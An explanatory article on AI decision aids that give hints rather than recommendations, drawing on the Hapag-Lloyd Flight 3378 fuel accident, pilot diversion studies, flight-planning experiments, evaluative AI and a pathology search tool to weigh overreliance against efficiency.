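# AI that gives hints instead of recommendations, and how hints can bias a user's reasoning

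## How people decide with an AI's help, and what counts as a hint

A decision aid is software that helps a person choose what to do, such as which patient to treat first or where to land a plane. Most decision aids built on artificial intelligence (AI) give *recommendations*, meaning they rank the options or name the one the user should choose. A smaller group gives *hints*, which draw attention to a fact, a gap or a question without naming an option to choose. For a pilot deciding where to land, a recommendation would name an airport, while a hint might be a red mark beside the crosswind at one airport.

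Designers who prefer hints hope that users will reason from the situation to their own decision. Researchers have tested this with airline pilots facing a *diversion*, a landing at an airport other than the planned destination. A diversion that went wrong in July 2000 shows what this decision involves and when an AI could give a hint.

### Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378

On 12 July 2000 an Airbus A310 took off from Chania in Crete for Hanover with 143 passengers, 8 crew and 16.8 tonnes of fuel. The landing gear would not retract fully. After four attempts the crew left it down, which greatly increased drag and so burned more fuel. Austria's accident investigators, the Unfalluntersuchungsstelle, reconstructed what followed almost minute by minute in *Flugunfall mit dem Motorflugzeug Type Airbus A310* (2006). Times are in UTC, two hours behind local time in Vienna.

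The pilots used the flight management system (FMS), an onboard computer that forecasts the fuel left on landing, to find out how far they could fly. It showed that they could not reach Hanover. The captain entered Munich, and the FMS forecast 3.3 tonnes, which he found acceptable. That figure shrank, and shortly before 10:00 he switched to Vienna, where the forecast was 2.6 tonnes. At 09:57 the copilot made the only written fuel check of the flight. The aircraft had burned 8.4 tonnes, about 60% more than planned. Neither pilot was alarmed, because the FMS still showed a comfortable reserve.

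The FMS's fuel forecast did not account for the drag of the lowered landing gear, and the pilots' manuals and training did not make this clear. Airbus later objected that the system had worked as designed, because it was not designed to predict fuel use with the gear down (FlightGlobal, 2007).

At 10:34 the forecast of fuel left on arrival in Vienna fell below 1.9 tonnes, the amount the copilot had calculated for 30 minutes of circling before landing. Under company rules, the crew should now have landed at the nearest suitable airport, and Zagreb was ten minutes away. The investigators found no sign that the crew reacted immediately. Nine minutes later the crew asked controllers for a more direct route and confirmed that they were going to Vienna. The low-fuel warning came at 11:01. At 11:09 the copilot proposed Graz, which was about 50 nautical miles away, while Vienna was 80, but the captain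 refused. Both engines stopped on the approach, and the aircraft hit the ground about 660 metres short of the runway. Twenty-six passengers had minor injuries, and repairs would have cost more than the aircraft was worth.

### A decision is a process

By the time the crew made the bad choice of Vienna over Zagreb, they had been making decisions for an hour and a half. The investigators observed that a crew on a routine flight can vary little besides altitude and speed, but counted 17 things these pilots had to settle after the gear fault, including fuel, weather, approach charts, repair facilities, a replacement aircraft, cost and the comfort of the passengers. Most of these depended on one another. To get through more of them in the time they had, the pilots considered each factor briefly in the light of experience and analysed none of them fully, which the investigators called "satisficing".

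*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) treats diversions in general as a long process. Pilots monitor the airports around them and keep a backup plan ready even when nothing is wrong. An aid that names an airport once an emergency has begun therefore supports only the end of this process.

Many European airlines train their pilots to break that work into steps with a checklist called FOR-DEC. Its origin is a working group that Lufthansa set up in autumn 1992 with the German Aerospace Center. Hörmann (1994), in *FOR-DEC*, presented it as a simple prescriptive model for training, meaning that it sets out how pilots ought to decide. Each part has a question attached:

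- Facts: what is the matter?
- Options: what could we do?
- Risks and benefits: what speaks for each option?
- Decision: which option do we take?
- Execution: how do we carry it out, and who handles which task?
- Check: is the plan still working?

The hyphen in FOR-DEC stands for a pause in which the crew asks whether anything essential is missing before it commits to a decision. Other checklists, such as DECIDE, divide the process differently, but the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation considers them essentially the same as FOR-DEC.

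No one knows how much FOR-DEC improves decisions. In *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams*, Soll, Proske and colleagues (2016) found no evaluation of any such model in real flying. They collected the experiences of 14 pilots recruited by forwarded e-mail. All 14 had used FOR-DEC successfully. Eleven valued it in situations that were complex or needed structure, and eight said that it needs enough time. One pilot argued that going through the steps only makes matters worse when there is a fire on board and an airport close by. Experienced pilots had also told the researchers in simulator sessions that crews sometimes use the checklist to justify a decision they have already made.

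The captain of Flight 3378 insisted that he and the copilot had made all their decisions using FOR-DEC, the airline's standard checklist. The investigators concluded that he stopped applying it only in the last twenty minutes or so. If the crew did follow it until then, it did not protect them, most likely because they entered the flight management system's forecast as a fact in the first step, "Facts".

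### How experts actually choose

Under FOR-DEC, pilots are supposed to lay out several options and compare them, but experienced people often consider one option at a time. In *recognition-primed decision making*, a model drawn from studies of experts at work, the expert recognises a familiar kind of situation and thinks of one suitable option. The expert imagines carrying it out, then does so if it holds up. The expert drops it and thinks of another only if it has shortcomings. Zhang, Storath and colleagues, in *Resilience Through Appropriation*, a 2023 interview study with pilots, point out that under this model an expert may never choose between options.

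The captain of Flight 3378 seems to have considered destinations one at a time. Munich replaced Hanover when there wasn't enough fuel to reach Hanover, and Vienna replaced Munich when the fuel forecast for Munich shrank. This method is quick and usually works well for experienced people, but it depends on imagining the outcome realistically. The investigators suspected that the captain thought so intensively about landing in Vienna that it seemed more probable to him than a landing he had thought through less.

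The result of a decision depends on *situation awareness*, whether the person compares options or tests them one at a time. Mica Endsley's definition, which is the usual one, has three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. The pilots of Flight 3378 noticed the excess fuel consumption, which the copilot wrote down, but they did not understand that the forecast ignored its cause. They therefore misjudged what would come next. Each shortcut that air traffic control granted hid the error longer, because a shorter route improved the forecast.

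### Forward and backward reasoning

*Forward reasoning* works from the facts of the situation towards a decision, while *backward reasoning* starts from a proposed decision and checks whether the facts allow it. At 10:34, forward reasoning would probably have led the crew to Zagreb, because they had little fuel, a rule about reserves to follow, and an airport ten minutes away. Their radio calls suggest that they reasoned backward, starting with Vienna as the destination and looking for ways to make it work, namely a shorter route and priority in landing.

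Experts often reason backward, taking a single option and checking it against the facts. Whether this is a problem depends on where the option comes from. In recognition-primed decision making, it comes from the expert's own reading of the situation, so the expert has already done some forward reasoning. An AI's recommendation, however, can arrive before the user has read the situation at all. The user may then look only at the facts that bear on the recommended option and never discover a better one.

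*Overreliance* means following an AI's output when one's own reasoning would have done better. The FMS was a conventional computer without any AI, but the crew relied on it in the same way, when they would have done better to estimate their fuel themselves. By the investigators' reconstruction, the aircraft burned about 3.7 tonnes between 10:01 and 10:33, or some 115 kilograms a minute. At that rate, the 4.3 tonnes then on board would last about 37 minutes, and Vienna was nearly an hour away. This calculation is crude because a descent burns less fuel than cruising, but the investigators judged that even a rough estimate from the fuel flow would have given the crew a realistic picture.

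The captain trusted the FMS because, right after the gear fault, it had shown that Hanover was out of reach, and he took this as evidence that it was allowing for the drag. People who rely too much on a system have often seen it be right.

### From plain data to a recommendation

Outputs differ in how much of the decision they state. The table lists seven kinds, from least to most directive, each with an example from Flight 3378. Three examples are invented, and some of the real ones come from people because the A310 had no AI adviser.

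| Kind of output | What it gives the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain data | A value, without comment | The fuel quantity at 09:57: 8.4 tonnes |
| Marked data point | A value singled out for attention | The low-fuel warning at 11:01, with 1,340 kg left |
| Question | Something to find out or think about | "Does the forecast include the drag of the gear?" (invented) |
| Comment on the user's own plan | A strength or weakness of what the user already intends | The copilot's remark at 11:12 that the FMS ignores the drag |
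| Shortlist | A few options, in no order | "Zagreb, Graz or Vienna" (invented) |
| Ranking | Options in order of merit | "First Zagreb, then Graz, then Vienna" (invented) |
| Single recommendation | One option to choose | The airline's message at 09:53 to divert to Vienna if the fuel sums for Munich caused problems |

Marked data points, questions and comments are hints as long as they name no option to choose. A shortlist names options, so it is a recommendation, even if the user makes the final choice. Plain data is neither, because it singles nothing out. A mark on a single data point, such as one airport's crosswind, is a *local hint*. The cockpit system that Zhang, Feger and colleagues later tested relies mainly on local hints.

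In practice, hints and recommendations can be hard to tell apart. Suppose that at 10:33 a screen lists Munich, Vienna and Zagreb and puts a red mark on any airport where the forecast fuel reserve is below 1.9 tonnes. The investigators' reconstruction gives about 0.9 tonnes for Munich and 1.8 for Vienna, so both are marked, while Zagreb, ten minutes away, is not. Each mark is a hint about one number, but a pilot who glances at the screen sees only one unmarked airport, which comes close to a recommendation. With ten airports and marks scattered over several columns, the same rule would leave the pilot far more to weigh up. Whether marks work as hints therefore depends on the other marks on the screen as well as on the design of each.

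Real systems also mix these kinds of help. Zhang and colleagues built a version of their system that gives recommendations by sorting the airports by the AI's evaluation and highlighting up to three of them. It also colours the values that fail a criterion. These colours explain a recommendation, while similar colours in the version without recommendations are the hints themselves. For the 2023 interviews, they had drawn separate prototypes, one that ranked airports and one that unobtrusively highlighted data, but they noted that a designer could easily combine the two.

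A fact can also suggest a course of action. At 09:40 the airline's operations centre asked the crew to recalculate for Stuttgart and added that another A310 was available there to take the passengers onward. If the centre had mentioned only the available aircraft, the crew would almost certainly still have understood that it was proposing Stuttgart.

A more directive output does not always have more influence. The crew turned down Stuttgart, and both pilots said independently that the airline's suggestions had not put them under pressure, though the copilot did take the 09:53 message about Vienna as confirmation of the crew's own decision. The FMS forecast of the fuel left on landing at Vienna held the crew to that destination longest, although it was plain data. The captain had to enter a destination to get the forecast, so he was asking a backward question, whether the fuel would last to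 the airport he had already picked. Such a number can also act as an anchor, a first value that pulls later judgements towards it, even though it is not a recommendation.

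## Why a designer would hold back the recommendation

Software that can compare airports on fuel, weather and runway length can usually rank them too. The usual argument for leaving out the ranking has three parts. First, a recommendation does not account for facts the system lacks, and the user can only accept or reject it. Second, the user ends up checking the system's answer, so anything outside the system goes unexamined. Third, a wrong recommendation can make the whole decision wrong, whereas a wrong hint affects only one judgement within it.

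### Facts the system does not have

One of the eight pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed in 2023 described landing gear that would not come down. The pilot would need to know whether the airport's fire service could lay a carpet of foam, evacuate 180 people and put out a fire. Other pilots mentioned free parking spots, the political situation and overland transport to the original destination. The first pilot doubted that any system could cover all of this.

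Engineers call a system *brittle* when it works well in the situations its designer foresaw but fails in others. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) identified brittleness as one of the critical problems of advanced decision aids. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder argued in *Weasel*, a paper on a military planning aid, that every decision aid is brittle because every model simplifies the world.

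A system that only gives hints has the same gaps. If its database contains nothing about foam, it will show no red mark. But when a system makes a recommendation, it has already weighed the facts, so a pilot who knows something extra must guess how it would have changed the result. If the system instead shows separate marks for fuel, weather and runway, the pilot can add the fire service as one more item.

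A user can only accept or reject a single recommendation, but can do more with a ranking. If a no-fly zone closed the best-looking airport, as the interviewers asked the pilots to imagine, a pilot with a ranked list could cross it out and look at the next one. In the recommending version of the cockpit system, pilots can also edit the criteria behind the ranking. A ranking helps less when new information changes how much each criterion matters, because the whole order may then be wrong.

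### Checking an answer instead of studying the situation

In the early 1990s a group at Ohio State University tested what a computer's suggestion does to a pilot's own reasoning. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a program for changing an aircraft's route in flight. The pilots had on average 9,300 hours of commercial flying behind them. Ten pilots used each version:

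- **Sketching only.** The pilot drew a route on a map, point by point, and the computer worked out fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes.
- **Routes on request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestion.** The computer also displayed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

The sketching version gave pilots plain data about their own plans and no hints. The experiment therefore tested the effect of leaving out the recommendation, but not of adding hints.

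All the pilots worked through the same four bad-weather cases, thinking aloud. The experimenters chose the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the program's suggested route was poor. It ran between two severe thunderstorms that might merge, but the program treated the forecast as certain and counted the gap as clear. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose this one, compared with three of the ten who could request routes and four of the ten who got the suggestion automatically.

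*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report for NASA by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, describes the result more strikingly, stating that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The actual counts were four pilots and one. If the designs made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about three times in ten.

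The first case gives firmer evidence, although the computer suggested a reasonable route. A line of storms blocked the way from Portland to the Chicago area, and all 30 pilots went around it to the north. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took the one it offered. Of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes, only two took that route, and six stayed farther from the storm.

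The pilots' spoken thoughts explain why. To draw the route leg by leg, sketchers had to zoom in on the point where the aircraft could turn back towards its destination. They could then see how close the next leg would pass to the storm, and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country, checked the time and fuel, and accepted it. They did not examine the forecast's uncertainty, which the program's model left out.

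In the San Antonio case, the pilots with automatic suggestions still put effort into exploring alternatives. Nine of the ten worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five of the ten sketchers. Several of them produced the better western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and fell back on the computer's eastern route without examining its dangers as closely. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, since these pilots had considered alternatives and went back to the suggestion when one failed.

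Leaving out the suggestion did not protect everyone either. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route did so on his own, picking each next point on the map without comparing whole routes.

In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, the researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Hayes and colleagues, summarizing the 1997 paper, reported that the program improved users' average performance at finding fuel-saving routes but made some users do worse when its answer was brittle. The harm seemed smaller when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's solution.

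### How far one error spreads

The San Antonio suggestion also shows how a recommendation passes on an error, because the false assumption that the forecast was certain determined the whole route. If the program had marked individual hazards instead, a pilot who distrusted the forecast could have discounted the marks that depended on it and still used the others. Zhang and colleagues designed their cockpit hints with this in mind. They expected pilots to find imperfect AI easier to work with if its output came in small pieces.

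This holds only when no single piece of information decides the matter. On Flight 3378, the wrong fuel forecast alone was enough to mislead the crew. Hints can also share a source. If one faulty weather model feeds the marks for ten airports, all ten can be wrong, leaving the pilot no correct mark to compare them with.

A hint system can also fail by leaving something unmarked. *Beyond Recommendations*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes a system by Lindvall and colleagues that guides pathologists to parts of a tissue image that might contain a tumour, without telling them how confident the AI is. A false alarm gives the pathologist an extra region to check, while a missed tumour could make the diagnosis wrong. The designers therefore set the system to miss as few tumours as possible, even though this produces more false alarms. A pathologist who finds nothing in the suggested regions can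 then be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear.

### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

Some designers remove the recommendation and also give the AI a different job. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks the reader to imagine two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never tells you what to do. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, three preferred Bluster. But Prudence has the more flattering name, and a preference expressed at a talk is weak evidence of which friend leads to better decisions.

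Miller complains that most AI decision aids work like Bluster, even those that explain their recommendations. The explanations justify the recommended option. A doctor can learn from them why the system chose diagnosis A over B, but they don't help the doctor compare B with C.

Miller's alternative is *evaluative AI*. The user proposes a hypothesis, such as a diagnosis, and the system lays out the evidence for and against it. The user can then ask about another hypothesis, or about the trade-offs between any two, until ready to decide. Miller sketches a screen that offers seven possible diagnoses for a skin lesion. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it.

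These comments are hints, but Miller's screen also puts the three most likely diagnoses in bold, which is a weak form of recommendation. Miller argues that this narrows the options without fixing the doctor's attention on one answer.

He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists in support. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion early and then looked for evidence against it. This is backward reasoning, but it starts from the doctor's own idea. Evaluative AI is meant to help with that kind of checking, so the case for it does not depend on forward reasoning being better at every stage.

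Miller and his colleagues later tested the approach. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a decision aid around *weight of evidence*, a measure of how strongly a fact *e* speaks for a hypothesis *h*:

W = log [ P(e given h) / P(e given not-h) ]

Suppose that 60% of basal cell carcinomas bleed and 20% of other lesions do (invented figures). The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm, about 1.1, is the weight of bleeding as evidence. The weight is positive, so bleeding supports a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma. If the percentages were reversed, the weight would be −1.1 and bleeding would count against the diagnosis. A fact that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero.

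In experiments by Miller and his colleagues, people who saw evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who got recommendations or only explanations. However, they went against the AI when it would have helped them slightly more often than people who got recommendations. The results favour evaluative AI, but Miller was testing his own proposal, so other groups would need to repeat the comparison. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies this approach to images and shows the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

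### Help with the hardest step

Evaluative AI starts once the user has a hypothesis to test, but people often get stuck before that. Zhang and colleagues derived a broader framework, called *process-oriented support*, from their experiment with 32 pilots. The designer examines the whole decision process, finds the step that people struggle with most, and uses AI to support that step.

When diverting a flight, pilots seem to need the most help with collecting information. Seven of the eight pilots in the 2023 interviews said the most valuable thing a tool could offer was ready access to relevant information. One described reading the weather from tiny printed slips and calling up approach charts one by one, which takes so long that pilots forget or overlook things. Another thought that people are bad at gathering this information but usually good at deciding once it has been filtered for them.

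Doctors often have to judge a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before they have enough data. An existing AI tool gives them a risk score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Researchers who studied how doctors used the tool proposed a redesign that suggests laboratory tests, chosen to reduce uncertainty about how the patient's condition will develop. This helps doctors learn more while the information can still change their decision.

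The framework allows recommendations. Experienced pilots may find the final choice easy once they have the facts, but beginners may find it the hardest step. A designer who applies the framework to a system for beginners could therefore end up building one that recommends.

### The case for giving the recommendation

In an emergency, a good recommendation saves time. The interviewed pilots said that when time is very short, they mostly check whether the first available option is feasible and do not compare several. A system that immediately names a suitable airport gives them that option, while with a table of hints they still have to find it themselves.

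Recommendations can also be better than what experts find by themselves. In the second case of the flight-planning experiment, pilots could pass a line of storms to the north or the south. The northern side had tailwinds, and 19 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer went that way. Four of the ten sketchers went south, into headwinds, which took about 3% more fuel and eight more minutes. Three sketchers had never opened the wind display. In the San Antonio case, one sketcher flew around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route needed.

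Layton and colleagues proposed keeping the suggestions but having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so pilots would have to look at the data to choose between them. But they warned that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one.

For people with no skill at a task, hints may be almost useless. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports the classic demonstration, in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A simple text classifier trained on the same task with 1,280 reviews was right about 87% of the 320 it had not seen. Each group of 80 workers received a different kind of help, and each worker judged 20 reviews.

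| Help given | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Important words highlighted, no answer shown | Slightly more than with no help |
| The classifier's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The answer and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Classifier alone | 87.0% |

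Without help, people did no better than chance. The highlights raised accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. Even this gain may have come from the training examples, where some participants noticed that a fake review used "my" many times. Showing the classifier's answer raised accuracy far more. Copying that answer every time would have scored 87%, so people's main problem here was that they followed it too little.

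This is strong evidence for recommendations when the machine is much better than the user and the user cannot judge the evidence. It applies less to pilots, who can read a crosswind figure. The highlights were also unusually poor hints. They marked words that mattered to the classifier but did not show whether each word suggested a genuine or a fake review, because that would have revealed the answer. Le and colleagues did show whether evidence counted for or against a hypothesis, and their participants did better with that evidence than with recommendations.

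Lai and Tan also found that an explanation can raise trust in a recommendation without containing any information, which is a reason for caution about recommendations that come with explanations. When they highlighted words at random beside the classifier's answer, people followed the answer more often than when it appeared alone.

Hints also take effort to use. Miller concedes that evaluative AI will probably require more thought than a recommendation and that users may like it less. Users have shown the same resistance to cognitive forcing, which makes them think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Miller also admits that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. A 2025 clinical case study, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, repeats the concern that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. According to the study,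 the extra effort is worthwhile where the stakes are medium or high, someone is accountable for the result, and there is time to explore.

Miller sets similar limits, recommending his approach for infrequent decisions of some importance, made by people who have time. He accepts that recommendations may work better when an organisation has to make many decisions. A diversion is rare and important, and the captain is accountable for it, but the crew may have only minutes to decide.

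### Efficiency against control

The designers of the cockpit system ran into this conflict while they were still comparing rough sketches. According to Zhang and colleagues, the closer an AI's output is to a ready-made decision, the more efficiently it helps the pilot when it is good. But when it is bad, being close to a ready-made decision also makes it harder for the pilot to steer the system towards something useful.

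Their two prototypes strike the balance differently. The one that ranks airports gives pilots some control by having them choose the criteria, order them by importance and set acceptable values before it shows any result. Pilots have little time for this in an emergency, so the system fills in criteria suited to the type of emergency. A pilot in a hurry can accept these without reading them, and the ranking is then based on the system's priorities instead of the pilot's.

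The prototype with hints doesn't ask for criteria or rank the options by merit, so the pilot has to weigh them. In the designers' example, the pilot has a table of seven airports and 21 rows of information to work through. To make this manageable in an emergency, the designers had the table run throughout the flight, so that the pilot would already know much of its contents when something went wrong.

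## How a system that only gives hints is built

The cockpit system with hints began as a set of linked screen drawings with no calculations behind them. Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described these drawings and the first three pilots' reactions to them in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*. The group had interviewed eight pilots by 2023, and then built a working version for its experiment with 32 others.

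### From a value to a mark

The design starts with a table of facts that could matter in a diversion. In the drawings, each column is an airport and each row is a criterion, such as flight time, braking action on the runway, average waiting time or whether the aircraft can refuel. The working version gives each airport a row instead. It lists the nearest airport first, but the pilot can sort by another column, such as fuel, by tapping its heading. A map above the table shows where the airports are, and a box beside the map contains the raw weather reports and official notices for the airport the pilot selects.

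The software adds hints to this plain data by comparing each value with a limit. A value that fails turns red, one that only just passes turns yellow, and the rest stay unmarked. (The drawings used warning icons.) The software does not add up the marks for each airport.

A hint about runway length needs only a simple comparison. Other hints in the drawings, such as heavy rain at the time of arrival or an ambulance helicopter that may not be available, depend on forecasts, which can be wrong. The working version took live flight data from a simulator, but Zhang and colleagues had fixed the weather and ground facilities for each scenario in advance, so its hints probably contained fewer mistakes than hints from real forecasts would.

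A mark is also unreliable if the value it checks is wrong. One of the first three pilots wanted the system to recalculate when conditions change, and gave the example of a mechanical fault that increases fuel consumption. The flight management system on Flight 3378 failed to do this, so a table that took its fuel figures from that system would have left Vienna's fuel unmarked until 10:34.

In the drawings, the pilot clicks on the mark to see the reason for it, for example that heavy traffic at Frankfurt could lengthen the wait. Selecting an airport opens a summary of its main problems. These explanations describe the airport, not how the software works. Even so, two of the first three pilots found the summaries more transparent than the ranking prototype, which shows how each criterion contributes to the result. Of all eight pilots, five praised the transparency of the hints and two praised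 the transparency of the ranking.

Some of the wording goes further than a hint. One summary contains a warning about a storm on the way to an airport and a runway with no braking action, followed by a request that the pilot consider another airport. This amounts to a recommendation against the first airport, although the summary doesn't name an alternative.

### Switching to an emergency

During normal flight, nobody knows what kind of diversion might come, so the software marks only problems that would matter in any diversion, such as a wet runway. When something goes wrong, the pilot selects the type of emergency and the limits change. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 16-knot crosswind, which may be of little concern with two working engines but can be critical after an engine failure, when the remaining engine already pushes the aircraft to one side. The software marks this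 value only after the pilot selects an engine failure. A solid black border around each new mark shows the pilot what has changed.

The switch can also make a problem less important. In the drawings, selecting a medical emergency reduces the importance of airport traffic, because the crew can declare an emergency. A small information symbol beside the changed value explains the reduction. New hints also appear for facts that did not matter before, such as an unreliable helicopter service.

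One pilot imagined using the switch to rehearse. On an uneventful flight, the crew could select "medical emergency", see which airports got new marks and plan for that case.

However, the designers have to anticipate the types of emergency. A pilot whose landing gear will not retract could select a technical failure, but the marks would help only if the designers had considered how lowered gear affects fuel consumption.

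### A ranking from the same data

The version that recommends airports uses the same kinds of facts and similar colours, but it also gives each airport a score. For each criterion, the software works out a subscore from how far the value is above or below the acceptable limit. It multiplies each subscore by a weight for the importance of the criterion and adds the results:

score = (weight 1 × subscore 1) + (weight 2 × subscore 2) + …

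Failing a criterion lowers an airport's subscore more than passing it by the same margin raises it. Without this rule, a very long runway could more easily make up for a dangerous crosswind.

Zhang and colleagues tuned this formula by hand, and it involves no machine learning. They argue that it is still opaque to pilots because its many criteria make it hard to tell why one airport ranks above another.

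In an invented example of what each design displays, an engine has failed and three airports are within reach. A value turns yellow if it passes by less than 10% of the limit. In the ranking, a value that passes scores its margin as a fraction of the limit, and a value that fails scores minus four times that fraction. The crosswind at Alder, one of the airports, is 3 knots over a limit of 15, or one fifth of the limit, so its subscore is −0.8. Multiplying by the crosswind's weight of 2 gives −1.60.

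| Criterion and limit | Weight | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time, at most 40 min | 2 | 20 min: +1.00 | 30 min: +0.50 | 38 min (yellow): +0.10 |
| Visibility, at least 5 km | 1 | 10 km: +1.00 | 8 km: +0.60 | 9 km: +0.80 |
| Crosswind, at most 15 knots | 2 | 18 knots (red): −1.60 | 9 knots: +0.80 | 12 knots: +0.40 |
| Spare runway, at least 500 m | 1 | 700 m: +0.40 | 525 m (yellow): +0.05 | 800 m: +0.60 |
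| Score | | 0.80 | 1.95 | 1.90 |

A pilot using the hint design sees the values and colours but no scores. Alder is at the top because it is nearest, and its crosswind is red. If the crosswind limit in normal flight was 25 knots, Alder had no marks until the pilot selected the engine failure. The pilot now has to decide whether exceeding the crosswind limit by 3 knots at Alder is worse than spending ten more minutes in the air and landing on a tight runway at Birch.

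A pilot who is shown the ranking sees Birch first, Cedar second and Alder last. Alder is last because of the extra penalty for failures. If failures counted no more than passes, its crosswind would lower its score by only 0.40, and Alder would come first with 2.00. The ranking also doesn't show how close Birch and Cedar are. If spare runway counted double, Cedar would lead Birch by 2.50 to 2.00.

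To build the ranking, someone has to decide in advance how many knots of crosswind count the same as a minute of flight. The hint design leaves that decision to the pilot, but the designer still has to use judgement to set the limits. If the crosswind limit were 19 knots, Alder's red mark would be yellow.

### What eight pilots thought

For the 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues interviewed seven airline pilots and a former fighter pilot who test-flies passenger aircraft. Each session lasted about two hours. The pilots talked through a difficult diversion they had experienced, then watched a video-call demonstration of both prototypes in a scenario where a passenger had a heart attack. Five preferred the ranking and two preferred the hints. Five said they would like a combination.

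After the first three interviews, Storath and colleagues had reported the opposite, that pilots seemed to prefer the unobtrusive hints. They had warned that this was work in progress, and the change shows that a preference among so few people is weak evidence.

The main reasons pilots gave for preferring the ranking were that it made the good options easier to spot and that its screen was less cluttered. One said it showed at a glance whether an airport would work. Two wanted the system to remove unsuitable airports altogether.

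All eight pilots discussed how to reduce clutter, especially in the hint prototype. However, the hint table was drawn with 147 cells (7 airports by 21 criteria), while the ranking table had only 60 (5 airports by 12 criteria). Some of the preference for the ranking may therefore have been a preference for a smaller table. Four pilots said the prototypes differed mainly in how they looked, with no big difference in what they did.

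A hint system can also have a smaller table. Five pilots wanted to hide airports they had ruled out, and three wanted more control over which criteria the hint table showed. But three complained that setting criteria in the ranking prototype was too complex, and three said a system should be useful without much configuration. A designer could meet both demands by showing a short table at first and letting the pilot add to it. The risk is that the designer leaves out a fact that turns out to matter.

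Pilots liked the hints mainly because they could use them before anything had gone wrong. Five praised the chance to plan ahead during normal flight, though most of them apparently did not realise that only the hint prototype offered it. One pilot, who had had four or five diversions in twelve years, doubted that pilots would accept a system they used only for diversions. Another expected that pilots who had followed the hints during the flight would already have in mind everything the ranking prototype would make them think about in an emergency. These are predictions, because nobody flew with either prototype. The pilots also disagreed about which prototype would be faster under time pressure.

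Seven of the eight pilots said they would use a system only if they could rely on it, and they did not want to wonder during an emergency whether it was right. Yet five said they would make their own decision before consulting it. To reconcile these answers, Zhang and colleagues suggest that pilots want to fit the system into their own reasoning and don't want checking it to become their main task. The pilots' questions support this. They asked how old the data was and where it came from, but none asked how the algorithm worked.

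The ranking prototype used green to mark the criteria that an airport met. One of the first three pilots thought this could lead to too much trust, while another said that a lot of green beside the chosen airport would feel good. The working version marks only problems, in yellow and red.

A third pilot said that after an accident, a pilot could show a judge a screenshot from a certified system and say that they had followed it. Storath and colleagues note that this could encourage pilots to follow the AI when in doubt. The legal protection would be clearest if the system named an airport, since a table of marks leaves the choice to the pilot.

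### Showing a pathologist where to look

A pilot can read any value in the table, marked or not. A tissue sample contains far more to look at, so hints save time only if the doctor skips most of the unmarked areas. Lindvall and Lundström designed the pathology tool mentioned earlier to be used this way (*Rapid Assisted Visual Search*, 2021).

The tool helps pathologists search for tumour cells in lymph nodes that surgeons remove along with a colon tumour. Tumour cells in a node can mean that the cancer has spread. Linköping University (2022), where Lindvall did his doctorate, reports that pathologists had told the developers the search is fairly easy but tedious. The pathologist first sees an overview of the tissue, and the tool then points out several suspicious areas.

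The designers had to decide how suspicious an area must look before the tool points it out. Suppose a sample has 1,000 areas and ten contain tumour cells (invented figures). With a strict cut-off, the tool might mark eight of the ten and five healthy areas. With a loose cut-off, it might mark all ten and 40 healthy areas. The strict cut-off is more accurate, at 99.3% compared with 96%, because it makes 7 errors instead of 40. But it leaves two areas with tumour cells unmarked, and the pathologist will probably not look there. The loose cut-off marks both, but the pathologist has to examine 50 areas instead of 13.

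The designers therefore put sensitivity, in the medical sense of the share of real tumours that the tool marks, ahead of accuracy. This works because a pathologist can look at a marked area and recognise healthy tissue. It would work much less well for users who cannot judge the marked areas, like the people who could not tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones.

In a test with six pathologists, the tool reduced the time needed while quality stayed the same, but six people are too few to show how often such a tool would miss a tumour. Image-recognition models can fail when a laboratory changes its supplier of dye, cuts the tissue thicker or has dust on the scanner. Developers now check for these causes, but Lindvall expects there are others nobody knows about yet. If the tool doesn't mark a tumour for such a reason, the pathologist may assume from the missing mark that the area is safe.

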